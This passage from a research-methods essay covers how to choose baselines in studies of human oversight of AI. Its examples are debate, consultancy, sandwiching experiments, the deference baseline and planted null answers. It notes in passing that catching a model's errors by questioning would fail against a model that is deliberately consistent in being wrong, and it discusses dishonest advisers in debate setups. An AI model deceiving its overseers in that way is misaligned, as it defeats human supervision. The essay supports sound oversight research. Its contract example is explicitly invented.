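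Researchers can use open consultancy, the more realistic baseline. *Confirmation bias* (2025) gave participants either open consultancy alone or open consultancy with an added intervention. Such a study is closer to ordinary use of an assistant, but it needs enough wrong answers to show whether people catch them.

Ordinary consultancy is too weak to establish that debate is worth using, and a win over it should not be reported without the unaided result. It is still a reasonable way to measure how far an opponent limits the damage done by a dishonest adviser. The choice of baseline should follow from the question:

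| Research question | Baseline that answers it |
|---|---|
| Does debate help judges at all? | The same kind of judge, unaided |
| Do the arguments add anything to the evidence they contain? | The quotations or other evidence without the arguments |
| Does an opponent protect judges from a dishonest adviser? | Ordinary consultancy, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers |
| Is debate better than one adviser that chooses its own answer? | Open consultancy, compared with open debate |
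| Do judges improve on the model they supervise? | Always accepting the model's answer |
| Do judges improve on a critic's advice? | Always accepting the critic's verdict |
| Does the protocol reward honesty more than simpler feedback would? | The agent score difference for an unaided judge and for a single argument |
| How much is lost because judges cannot see the source? | A judge who reads the full source |

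## Does a person with an AI assistant beat simply trusting it?

In the first experiment to test this, people who could question a language model got about 10 percentage points more answers right than the model did with its best prompting. But human overseers often score below the deference baseline, which is the score they would get by accepting every answer. In two later experiments, in which the model was right 75% of the time, people scored slightly below that baseline.

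### Cotra's proposal

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching as practice for supervising models that know more than everyone. Nobody can check whether such a model is giving the best answers it could, so Cotra suggested starting with tasks where somebody can still check.

In one of Cotra's examples, people fluent in both English and French first train a model to translate, which sets the target. Then people who barely know one of the languages try to get the same quality from the model by another method. The model is "sandwiched" between the two groups. In reply to a comment on the proposal, Cotra agreed that the non-experts should not even have data from the experts. Another commenter pointed out that researchers can turn capable people into non-experts by giving them too little time.

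### The first sandwiching experiment

Bowman and colleagues used both kinds of non-expert. One task used MMLU, a collection of practice questions for exams from school to professional level, many of which need specialised knowledge. The other used the QuALITY story questions and allowed participants five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. All the questions had four options. The assistant was a chat model from Anthropic with 52 billion parameters. Participants could ask it anything and reset the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer again.

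Each person answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The results cover four people per task and exclude the strong performer in each group. Including those two would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% on MMLU and 57% on QuALITY.

| Who answered | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
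| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, four answers combined | 78.0% | 86.0% |

With the best prompting, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and answered from the version that a reward model rated highest. On MMLU, the prompt also included five solved examples. People with the model beat the directly prompted model by about 18 points on both tasks, but they beat the best-prompted model by only 10. The deference baseline depends on how well the researchers prompt the model, so a poor prompt makes human supervision look more valuable.

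In this small experiment, four people answered the same 100 questions, so the margin of error for 75.4% is between 4 and 8 points, depending on how often they got the same questions wrong. The model's scores come from the full question sets, but the 100 questions that people answered with its help may have been a little easier or harder than average.

Bowman and colleagues also made the task easier than Cotra had proposed by revealing the correct answer after each question. This let participants see which ways of questioning the model worked, feedback that someone supervising a model on a question nobody can answer would not have. Participants don't seem to have learned much from it, since their accuracy with the model rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the questions.

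Confidence was a poor guide to the remaining mistakes. When the researchers combined the four participants' MMLU answers, weighted by confidence, 84 of the 100 combined answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%, but only 81% of those were right.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

A participant could have scored about as well on MMLU without any skill at questioning the model, by following a simple rule: answer if you know, otherwise accept the model's answer. Suppose people know a share k of the answers and guess among the four options on the rest. Their unaided accuracy is then

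k + (1 − k)/4

This equals 57.2% if k is 43%. If they accept the model's answer on the other 57% of questions, and it is right on 57.2% of those, their accuracy is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 75.6%

The participants scored 75.4%. For QuALITY, k is 31% and the same sum gives about 72%, short of the 76.8% they achieved.

The calculation is only an illustration. It assumes that people either know an answer or have no idea, and that they can tell which. Most importantly, it assumes that the model is equally accurate on the questions people know and the questions they don't. If the model were right on the same 43% of MMLU questions that people know and right only by chance on the rest, deferring to it would leave people at 57%. If its right answers were almost all on questions people didn't know, following the rule would raise their score to nearly 100%.

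Questions that are hard for people are probably often hard for models too. If the model were right on 70% of the questions people knew, it would be right on only 48% of the rest, given its 57.2% average. The rule would then yield 70%, leaving about five points of the participants' score unexplained.

On the other hand, participants may have got better answers from the model than the direct prompt did, since many asked it to explain its reasoning step by step. If the formula uses the best-prompted model's accuracy, the rule gives 80% on MMLU and 77% on QuALITY. Participants did worse than that on MMLU and about as well on QuALITY.

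The story questions provide better evidence that people were checking the model's work. Participants asked it for the passage containing the answer, then looked it up in the story. Checking a quotation takes seconds, while finding it unaided could mean reading most of the story. But the participants' lead of about five points over the 72% is within the margin of error.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues searched the conversation logs for traces of the simple rule. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On QuALITY, conversation length made no difference.

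We would expect this pattern if people answered immediately when they knew the answer, or asked once and accepted the reply. However, people also talk longer about questions they find hard, so it could appear even if every extra message helped. To learn more, Recchia and colleagues needed questions that participants probably couldn't answer themselves.

### An assistant that is right three times out of four

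The researchers recruited 192 people through Prolific and gave each person four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. Participants chatted with GPT-3.5, according to the method and appendix, although the introduction to this study mentions GPT-4. The team used GPT-4 only in its second study. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four, and told participants that it was right most of the time but not always.

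Participants gave a first answer, questioned the model for as long as they liked, and answered again. The instructions recommended the tactics that Bowman and colleagues' participants had found useful, such as asking for specific facts first and resetting the conversation to expose contradictions. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, a large improvement but still significantly below the 75% that participants would have scored by copying the model's direct answers.

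Half of the participants first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no significant effect on how much people improved. People who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate than the others when the model's direct answer was wrong, and about as accurate when it was right. Reading the arguments also made their final probabilities less accurate overall, because they trusted a usually reliable model less.

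Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had answered wrongly, and 72 of them got it right. Some of these successes had little to do with oversight. In 20 cases the model gave the right answer when the participant asked, and four people seem to have clicked the opposite of what they meant. In 40 cases, about a fifth of the 192, participants caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways. This method depends on the model being inconsistent, so it would fail if the model was wrong in the same way every time or deliberately kept its answers consistent.

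In the second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people internet access and much more time. They hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received a list of follow-up questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

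The group with the list of suggested questions scored 73% and the group without it scored 74%. Experts thought only about 40% of the questions were likely to help, so this was a weak test of guided research. Another ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. With just ten people, the average could easily be off by about eight points.

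Scores varied much less among people who saw GPT-4's answers. The standard deviation was 4 points in the group without the list and 12 among the ten people who worked alone. This may be because most people largely followed GPT-4, since anyone who always accepted its answer would score exactly 75%.

More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a later wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, and a wrong answer can contain many true claims. They call this confirmation bias, but ordinary misleading evidence could have the same effect. A study could separate the two by having some people do the research before they see the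 model's answer.

### A hundred experiments with people and AI

The same difficulty appears outside research on scalable oversight. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. The paper reports results as Hedges' g, a difference in performance divided by the standard deviation, where about 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium.

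People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (g = −0.23). A developer who reported only the first comparison could call almost any assistant a success, even though the AI would often have done better without the person.

When people were better than the AI to begin with, the combination of the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). Both results appeared in one experiment that used the same design for two tasks. People classifying pictures of birds improved from 81% to 90% accuracy with help from an AI that was right 73% of the time. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews improved from 55% to 69% with another AI of the same accuracy, but still did worse than the AI alone.

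Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The answer-or-defer rule can test this idea because it gives the score of someone who knows exactly when to trust the AI. The table applies the rule to four tasks, under the same assumptions as before.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Answer or defer (calculated) | People with AI |
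|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 57% | 57% | 76% | 75% |
| Timed QuALITY | 49% | 59% | 72% | 77% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, with chat | 55% | 75% | 78% | 71% |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 76% | 69% |

On the last two tasks, people knew very little and scored lower than the AI did alone, so they must have overruled it too often when it was right. Recchia and colleagues' chat study suggests that people do this because they are overconfident. Before talking to the model, participants who said they were doing more than guessing were right only 60% of the time. They would have done better to accept the answers of the model, which was right 75% of the time, but people who feel fairly sure have little reason to do so.

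Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis involved choosing between fixed options, often with help from older and more specialised AI. On tasks that involved creating something, such as text or images, a person and an AI together did slightly better than either alone, but the gain was not statistically significant. Results varied greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor prediction for any particular assistant.

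Feedback may be another reason for the differences. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten included conditions in which people learned the right answer after each case. With feedback, the person and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it, slightly worse (g = −0.17). The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers (0.30 with feedback, −0.31 without).

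This fits the contrast between Bowman and colleagues' participants, who received feedback and beat the model, and Recchia and colleagues' participants, who received no feedback. But none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, and Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. Even if feedback helps, overseers can get it only on questions whose answers someone eventually learns.

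### Mistakes corrected and right answers spoiled

A person can change the model's score in two ways, by correcting its mistakes or by rejecting its right answers. As in the formula for consultancy, let q be the share of questions the model gets right, and let a and b be the person's accuracy when it is right and when it is wrong. Someone who always defers scores q. A person beats that only if

(1 − q)b > q(1 − a)

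The left side is the share of all questions on which the person corrects a mistake, and the right side is the share on which they change a right answer to a wrong one. Overall accuracy depends only on the difference between the two. A person who never intervenes gets the same score as one who corrects ten mistakes and makes ten right answers wrong, although only the second has shown any ability to find mistakes.

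In Recchia and colleagues' chat study, participants were right on 37.5% of the questions the model got wrong (72 of 192). Given their overall accuracy of 71%, they must have been right on about 82% of the questions it got right. At these rates, the model would have to be right less than about 68% of the time for them to beat simply trusting it. The next table shows how the same people would do with models of different accuracy if both rates stayed the same.

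| Model's accuracy (deference baseline) | Accuracy of the person with the model | Right answers the person could spoil and still break even |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64% | 25% |
| 75% | 71% | 12.5% |
| 90% | 78% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 82% | 0.4% |

The people in this example fall behind because there are fewer mistakes to find and more right answers to wrongly overrule, even though they become no worse at finding mistakes. In practice, people would probably learn to overrule a very accurate model less often, which would help them, but its remaining mistakes would tend to be harder to spot.

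As models improve, people also gain less from knowing things the model doesn't. Under the assumptions of the answer-or-defer rule, a person who knows a share k of the answers gains k(1 − q) over always deferring, where q is the model's accuracy. With k at 43%, the gain is 18 points for a model as accurate as the one in Bowman and colleagues' experiment, 4 points for one that is right 90% of the time, and less than half a point at 99%. Recchia and colleagues argue that the 2022 result may have relied on this kind of advantage and so might not carry over to more capable models.

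A human check can be useful even if it loses to the deference baseline. Suppose the people in the table review 100 answers from the 90% model. They correct about 4 of its 10 mistakes and reject about 16 of its 90 right answers. If the two kinds of error are equally bad, the review does harm. It helps if letting a mistake through is more than about four times as bad as rejecting a right answer, as it might be with a drug dose or a command that deletes data.

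### When the person knows what the model cannot

A model can learn the answers to exam questions, but when the task is to carry out someone's wishes, that person has information the model lacks, however capable it is. A commenter on Cotra's proposal compared sandwiching to a business owner and a lawyer drafting a contract, where only the owner knows what the contract is for and only the lawyer knows how to write it.

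Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested a similar case, in which someone who isn't a software developer wants a website. Their system breaks the project into small parts and asks simple multiple-choice questions about each one. The user can also answer "don't know" or "don't care". The model then writes a requirements document. The score is the share of the user's actual requirements that the document meets.

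When GPT-5 wrote the document, the structured questions led to a score of 67%, compared with 50% after a free-form chat. OpenAI's coding tool Codex scored 48% working from the initial request without asking any questions. Codex's score is the closest equivalent to the deference baseline, and it is low because the request left out most of what the user wanted.

However, another AI model played the user in these comparisons, and a model also scored the results. The test with a real person involved one hired non-expert and ten projects. The documents matched the requirements better as that person answered more questions, but results from one person can't show how much people in general would gain. Zhou and colleagues had also given their user the requirements in advance, whereas real customers often don't know what they want until they see it.

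## How should a study choose and report its weak baselines?

Researchers should choose each weak baseline to expose one particular fault, and decide before collecting data what score would make them distrust the study. Otherwise they can easily explain away a bad score. If a null chatbot wins 12% of its votes, researchers can call the judges reasonably careful or careless, depending on whether they like their main result.

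### Matching the baseline to the fault

The table pairs common faults with baselines that isolate them.

| Possible fault | Baseline | Result if the fault is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Judges don't read the answers | A fluent answer to a different question | It almost never wins |
| Judges favour long answers | A short and a long answer to a different question, in the same tone | Both win equally rarely |
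| Judges miss factual errors | A copy of a correct answer with one false date | The correct version nearly always wins |
| Judges reward a quality the ballot doesn't ask about | Output that lacks only the quality on the ballot | It loses to output that has that quality |
| Judges' standards change over time | The same two frozen models every month | The split of votes stays the same |
| An assistant adds nothing | Unaided judges, and always accepting the assistant's answer | Judges with the assistant beat both |

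The null answer in the first row should be fluent because people can reject garbled text at a glance. To reject a sensible answer to the wrong question, they have to read both the question and the answer.

The researchers should then write down the numerical score they expect. A pilot with a few careful people will show whether attentive judges ever prefer the baseline. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, lists piloting the evaluation and calibrating its baselines among the steps to complete before the main run. Early planning need not add paperwork, since researchers can fill in most of the Human Evaluation Datasheet, a standard form for describing such experiments, before they begin, according to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021).

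### What score would invalidate the study?

The limit depends on what the study has to detect. Suppose chatbot A deserves to beat chatbot B 60% of the time, and the researchers want an 80% chance of finding a significant difference. They need about 196 votes if every judge pays attention. Random votes shrink A's ten-point margin over an even split, so if a share e of the votes is random, the number they need rises to

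n = 196 / (1 − e)²

The study would need about 306 votes if 20% are random and 544 if 40% are. Researchers who can collect 300 votes can tolerate a lapse rate of about 20%, which corresponds to a null win rate of 10%. If the null chatbot wins more often than that, they should not draw conclusions from a failure to find a difference between A and B. They could still believe a clear win for A, because random votes spread evenly between A and B don't produce one.

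Researchers should also decide whether the limit applies to the estimate itself or to the upper end of its 95% interval. The second rule is much stricter. With 140 votes and a 10% limit, it would allow a null chatbot at most 7 wins (5%).

### Blinding and the number of votes

Judges can recognise a planted answer by its formatting, its length or how quickly it appears, so these should match the genuine answers. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to strip identifying data from the outputs, shuffle them and use graders who have no other role in the study. Its 33 recommendations are for experiments that give only some people access to AI.

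Unaided judges will know they have no help, but they can use the same interface as the others, with the AI features switched off. Otherwise, some of the assistant's apparent benefit might come from a clearer layout. The researchers should also check that nobody in the unaided group consults a chatbot.

To estimate a null win rate w to within a margin d, researchers need about 1.96² × w(1 − w) / d² votes.

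| Expected null win rate | Votes for ±3 points | Votes for ±5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 203 | 73 |
| 10% | 385 | 139 |
| 20% | 683 | 246 |

The lapse rate is twice the null win rate, so its margins are ±6 and ±10 points. The numbers are also calculated as if each vote came from a different person. If each rater judges m null items, and one rater's verdicts on them have a correlation of ρ, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many votes. With four items per rater and a correlation of 0.3, the required number rises from 385 to 732. Showing each rater one null item is the most efficient way to learn about the group, but it reveals very little about any one person.

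### What to report

Readers need to know how the researchers made the baseline and to see examples, because a supposedly wrong answer may be defensible, in which case the judges who chose it did nothing wrong.

The baseline's score needs an interval because a perfect result from a small sample proves little. A null chatbot that wins none of 20 votes could still have a true win rate as high as about 16%. If it wins none of 300 votes, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

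Reporting results both before and after excluding raters shows whether the conclusion depends on which raters were excluded. Reporting the share excluded also helps, because results are easier to trust when a study drops 5% of its raters than when it drops 40%.

Breaking the results down by rater shows whether a few people made most of the careless choices, and breaking them down by position shows whether raters habitually clicked on one side. A breakdown by date is also useful because researchers often change a study while it is running. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues recruited participants for their second study in two waves and changed the instructions and pay in between. In the first wave, people who received GPT-4's list of research questions were significantly less accurate than those who did not (72% against 74%). In the second, they scored 75% against 74%, a difference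 well within chance. This change between waves is not visible in the combined figures.

Studies of AI assistance should report accuracy separately for questions the model got right and questions it got wrong, because overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the model is right.

Finally, a study should report chance, unaided judges, deference and a ceiling side by side. The ceiling is the score of experts, or of judges with the full evidence, and shows how much improvement was possible.

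### A filled-in example

Suppose researchers want to know whether an AI reviewer helps people judge answers to questions about contracts. They have 200 pairs of answers, one right and one wrong in each pair, and the reviewer recommends the right answer in 160 of them. Each of 300 crowd workers judges 20 pairs, 16 with a right recommendation and four with a wrong one. For each pair, the workers choose an answer, reconsider and choose again. A random half of the workers see the reviewer's recommendation and reasoning before their second choice.

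Each worker also judges one planted pair, in which the wrong answer is about a different contract. The researchers count only the worker's first choice here, so the reviewer cannot influence it. Before starting, they predicted that this null answer would win at most 5% of the time, and they required the upper end of the interval for its win rate to stay below 10%. They also planned to repeat the analysis without workers who averaged less than 20 seconds per pair.

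| What to report | Invented result (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| How they made the null answer | Took a correct answer about another contract, matched for length; five examples in the appendix |
| Null win rate | 18 of 300, or 6.0% (3.8% to 9.3%) |
| Null win rate without 24 fast workers | 12 of 276, or 4.3% (2.5% to 7.4%) |
| Null wins by position | 10 of 150 on the left, 8 of 150 on the right |
| Null wins by date | 7 of 150 in week one, 11 of 150 in week two |
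| Chance | 50% |
| Unaided workers | 58% (56% to 60%) |
| Workers with the reviewer | 76% (74% to 78%) |
| Always accepting the recommendation | 80% |
| Contract lawyers with no time limit | 94% (91% to 96%) |
| Accuracy when the recommendation was right | 60% unaided, 85% with the reviewer |
| Accuracy when the recommendation was wrong | 50% unaided, 40% with the reviewer |
| Accuracy without the fast workers | 59% unaided, 77% with the reviewer |
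| Middle half of workers with the reviewer | 70% to 85% |

The recommendations in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* include a template for the main claim. It names the people and task, the kind of AI access, the effect with its interval, the comparison group, the period, and the limits of the result. Following it, the researchers could defend this sentence:

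> Crowd workers judged these 200 pairs of answers over two weeks. Access to the AI reviewer raised their accuracy by 18 points (15 to 21) compared with reconsidering alone, but they still scored 4 points lower than they would have by accepting every recommendation. When the recommendation was wrong, access lowered their accuracy by 10 points (3 to 17). Other tasks and reviewers would need separate tests.

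A worker who accepted every recommendation unread would have scored 80%, more than workers scored with the AI reviewer. Without the row on always accepting the recommendation, a reader would see that the reviewer raised accuracy from 58% to 76%, halfway to the lawyers' 94%, and could easily conclude that people with an AI reviewer make good overseers.

Leaving out the null win rate would mislead readers in the other direction. A rate of 6% implies that about 12% of verdicts were random. If the same was true of the final choices, the attentive choices were right about 79.5% of the time, so inattention could explain nearly all of the four-point shortfall. Inattention cannot explain the 40% accuracy on wrong recommendations, because random choices would pull that figure towards 50%, so the reviewer evidently talked some people out of right answers.

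### What existing guidance asks for

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) provides a form for recording the details of a single experiment in which people judge language systems. Researchers report which quality checks they used, such as "known bad/good outputs", and whether they excluded evaluators who failed them. The form also has questions about preregistration and statistical power.

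*HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) asks for a description of each quality check, but not for the scores that the known bad outputs received. It also tells authors to leave excluded evaluators out of the total number of evaluators, whereas the original version of the form asked for everyone who took part. Ji and colleagues would therefore enter 173 evaluators for their first round, although 249 people took part. Unless they mentioned the other 76 elsewhere on the form, a reader would not learn that three in ten participants had failed to rate a garbled chatbot significantly below the genuine ones.

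Shimorina and Belz (2022) acknowledge that completing the datasheet takes substantial effort. Adding two entries, for the baseline's score and the number of people excluded, would take little more.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, recommends that developers describe their human baselines by stating how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. If there is no human baseline, developers should explain why and provide another point of comparison. In an oversight study, the same details would make the figures for unaided judges and experts easier to interpret, because an "unaided" judge with a search engine is a much stronger baseline than one without.

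The 33 recommendations for randomised trials come closest to what an oversight experiment needs. Researchers should justify their choice of control group, fix exclusion rules in advance, report results with and without the excluded people, and set thresholds for pausing the study if data quality falls. For new claims about the effects of AI, the recommended significance threshold is 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, which requires about 70% more participants to keep an 80% chance of detecting an effect. None of the recommendations requires the AI system's score without a person, so a study could follow them all and still omit the deference baseline. Their developers describe them as a starting point and have not yet tested whether following them improves research.

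Most published work falls well short of these standards. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 computational linguistics conference papers from 2024 and 2025 that used people to judge long AI-generated texts. It checked each paper for 20 details that would help others repeat the evaluation, counting any mention, however brief. More than half reported seven or fewer. Only 22% described a procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgments, and 6% described filtering out bad data, for example with attention checks. None used a power analysis to choose the sample size.

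The median sample was 170 items. With one vote per item, a study of that size could estimate a 10% win rate only to within about 4.5 percentage points, even if every item were a null item. Small studies can still use null items to detect gross carelessness, but not to correct their results precisely.

### Votes spent on bad output

Judges spend time on planted items that they could have spent on genuine ones. In Ji and colleagues' design, one conversation in six was with the control and so produced no direct information about the chatbots being compared.

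Null votes are easiest to justify in large studies, because the number needed depends on the precision required and not on the size of the study. The 139 votes needed for a margin of five points would be 46% of a study with 300 votes, but only 1.4% of one with 10,000. A small study could instead plant known errors in copies of genuine answers, which would test attention less cleanly but also show which errors the judges can detect. Several small studies that recruit from the same pool at the same time could share a control.

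### Ordinary answers look better after a terrible one

Judges may give an ordinary answer a higher score because they have just seen a terrible one, which psychologists call a contrast effect. Chen and colleagues found that arena voters were no harsher after a battle involving a strong model, but a null system is a more extreme contrast.

Shuffling the order of the conversations largely protects the chatbots' ranking. With one control among six conversations in random order, each genuine chatbot comes directly after the control one time in six. If that position adds 6 points on a 100-point scale, every chatbot's average rises by 1 point and the ranking stays the same. If the same chatbot always followed the control, it would gain the full 6 points. Researchers can measure the effect by comparing scores given directly after the control with scores for the same chatbots in other positions.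 If the absolute scores matter, they can put the control last, as long as judges don't learn to expect it there.

Head-to-head votes should be less vulnerable, since a terrible answer in the previous pair would make both answers in the next pair look better.

The contrast with the control can also distort the analysis. When researchers adjust scores for harsh and lenient raters, they should calculate each rater's average and spread without the control. Otherwise, a rater who gives the control a very low score would appear to have a wide spread, and the adjustment would shrink the differences between that rater's scores for the genuine systems, leaving the most discerning raters with the least influence.

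### Raters who learn to spot the control

People who do many rating tasks may learn to recognise planted items and pay attention only to those. The null win rate would then fall while the quality of the other verdicts stayed the same or got worse.

Raters are less likely to learn to recognise null answers if researchers use many different ones and show each person only one or two. Researchers can also plant some less obvious items, such as a correct answer paired with a copy containing two false dates. If experienced raters reject null answers more often than newcomers do but are no better at picking the correct answer in these pairs, they have probably learned to recognise the test. Crowd workers can warn one another about planted items, so researchers should replace the items regularly.

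### Deception and consent

Judges who consent to compare chatbots may not expect one of them to be fake. The simplest remedy is to state on the consent form that some answers are deliberately faulty and serve as quality checks, without saying which ones, so that judges remain blind to individual items.

The warning may make people more careful than usual, so the study could underestimate how careless they are elsewhere. That matters little if everyone in the study receives the same warning and the researchers want to correct only their own results, but more if they want to know how ordinary users behave. A study that withholds the information needs approval from an ethics board and should explain the deception to participants afterwards, as the guidelines for randomised trials also recommend. Ji and colleagues had their protocol approved by their university's research ethics committee. Only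 11% of the papers Mei and colleagues read reported whether an ethics board had considered the study.

Researchers should explain planted factual errors to participants afterwards, even if the consent form mentioned them. A participant who missed a false drug dose could remember it as true. Researchers should also pay people who fail a check, since careful raters sometimes fail.

### Exclusion rules chosen after the results

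Researchers who have seen the data can try excluding judges who took less than 10, 20 or 30 seconds, or who chose the null answer, and report the version they like best. Each rule sounds reasonable on its own, and a reader can't tell how many they tried.

Researchers should register one exclusion rule in advance. In their first study, Recchia and colleagues registered that they would exclude and replace anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. Unexpected problems, such as a bot that submits 40 identical forms, may justify a new rule later. Researchers should then label that rule as new and report the results under both rules.

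Even an exclusion rule chosen in advance can bias a comparison between randomly assigned groups if the AI's help affects who breaks the rule. An AI reviewer makes quick decisions easier, so a minimum-time rule might remove careful people from the assisted group and careless ones from the unaided group. The main analysis should therefore keep everyone, as in the contract example, and a secondary check should apply the exclusions. Researchers who want to exclude people from the main analysis should use a test that everyone takes before the groups are assigned.
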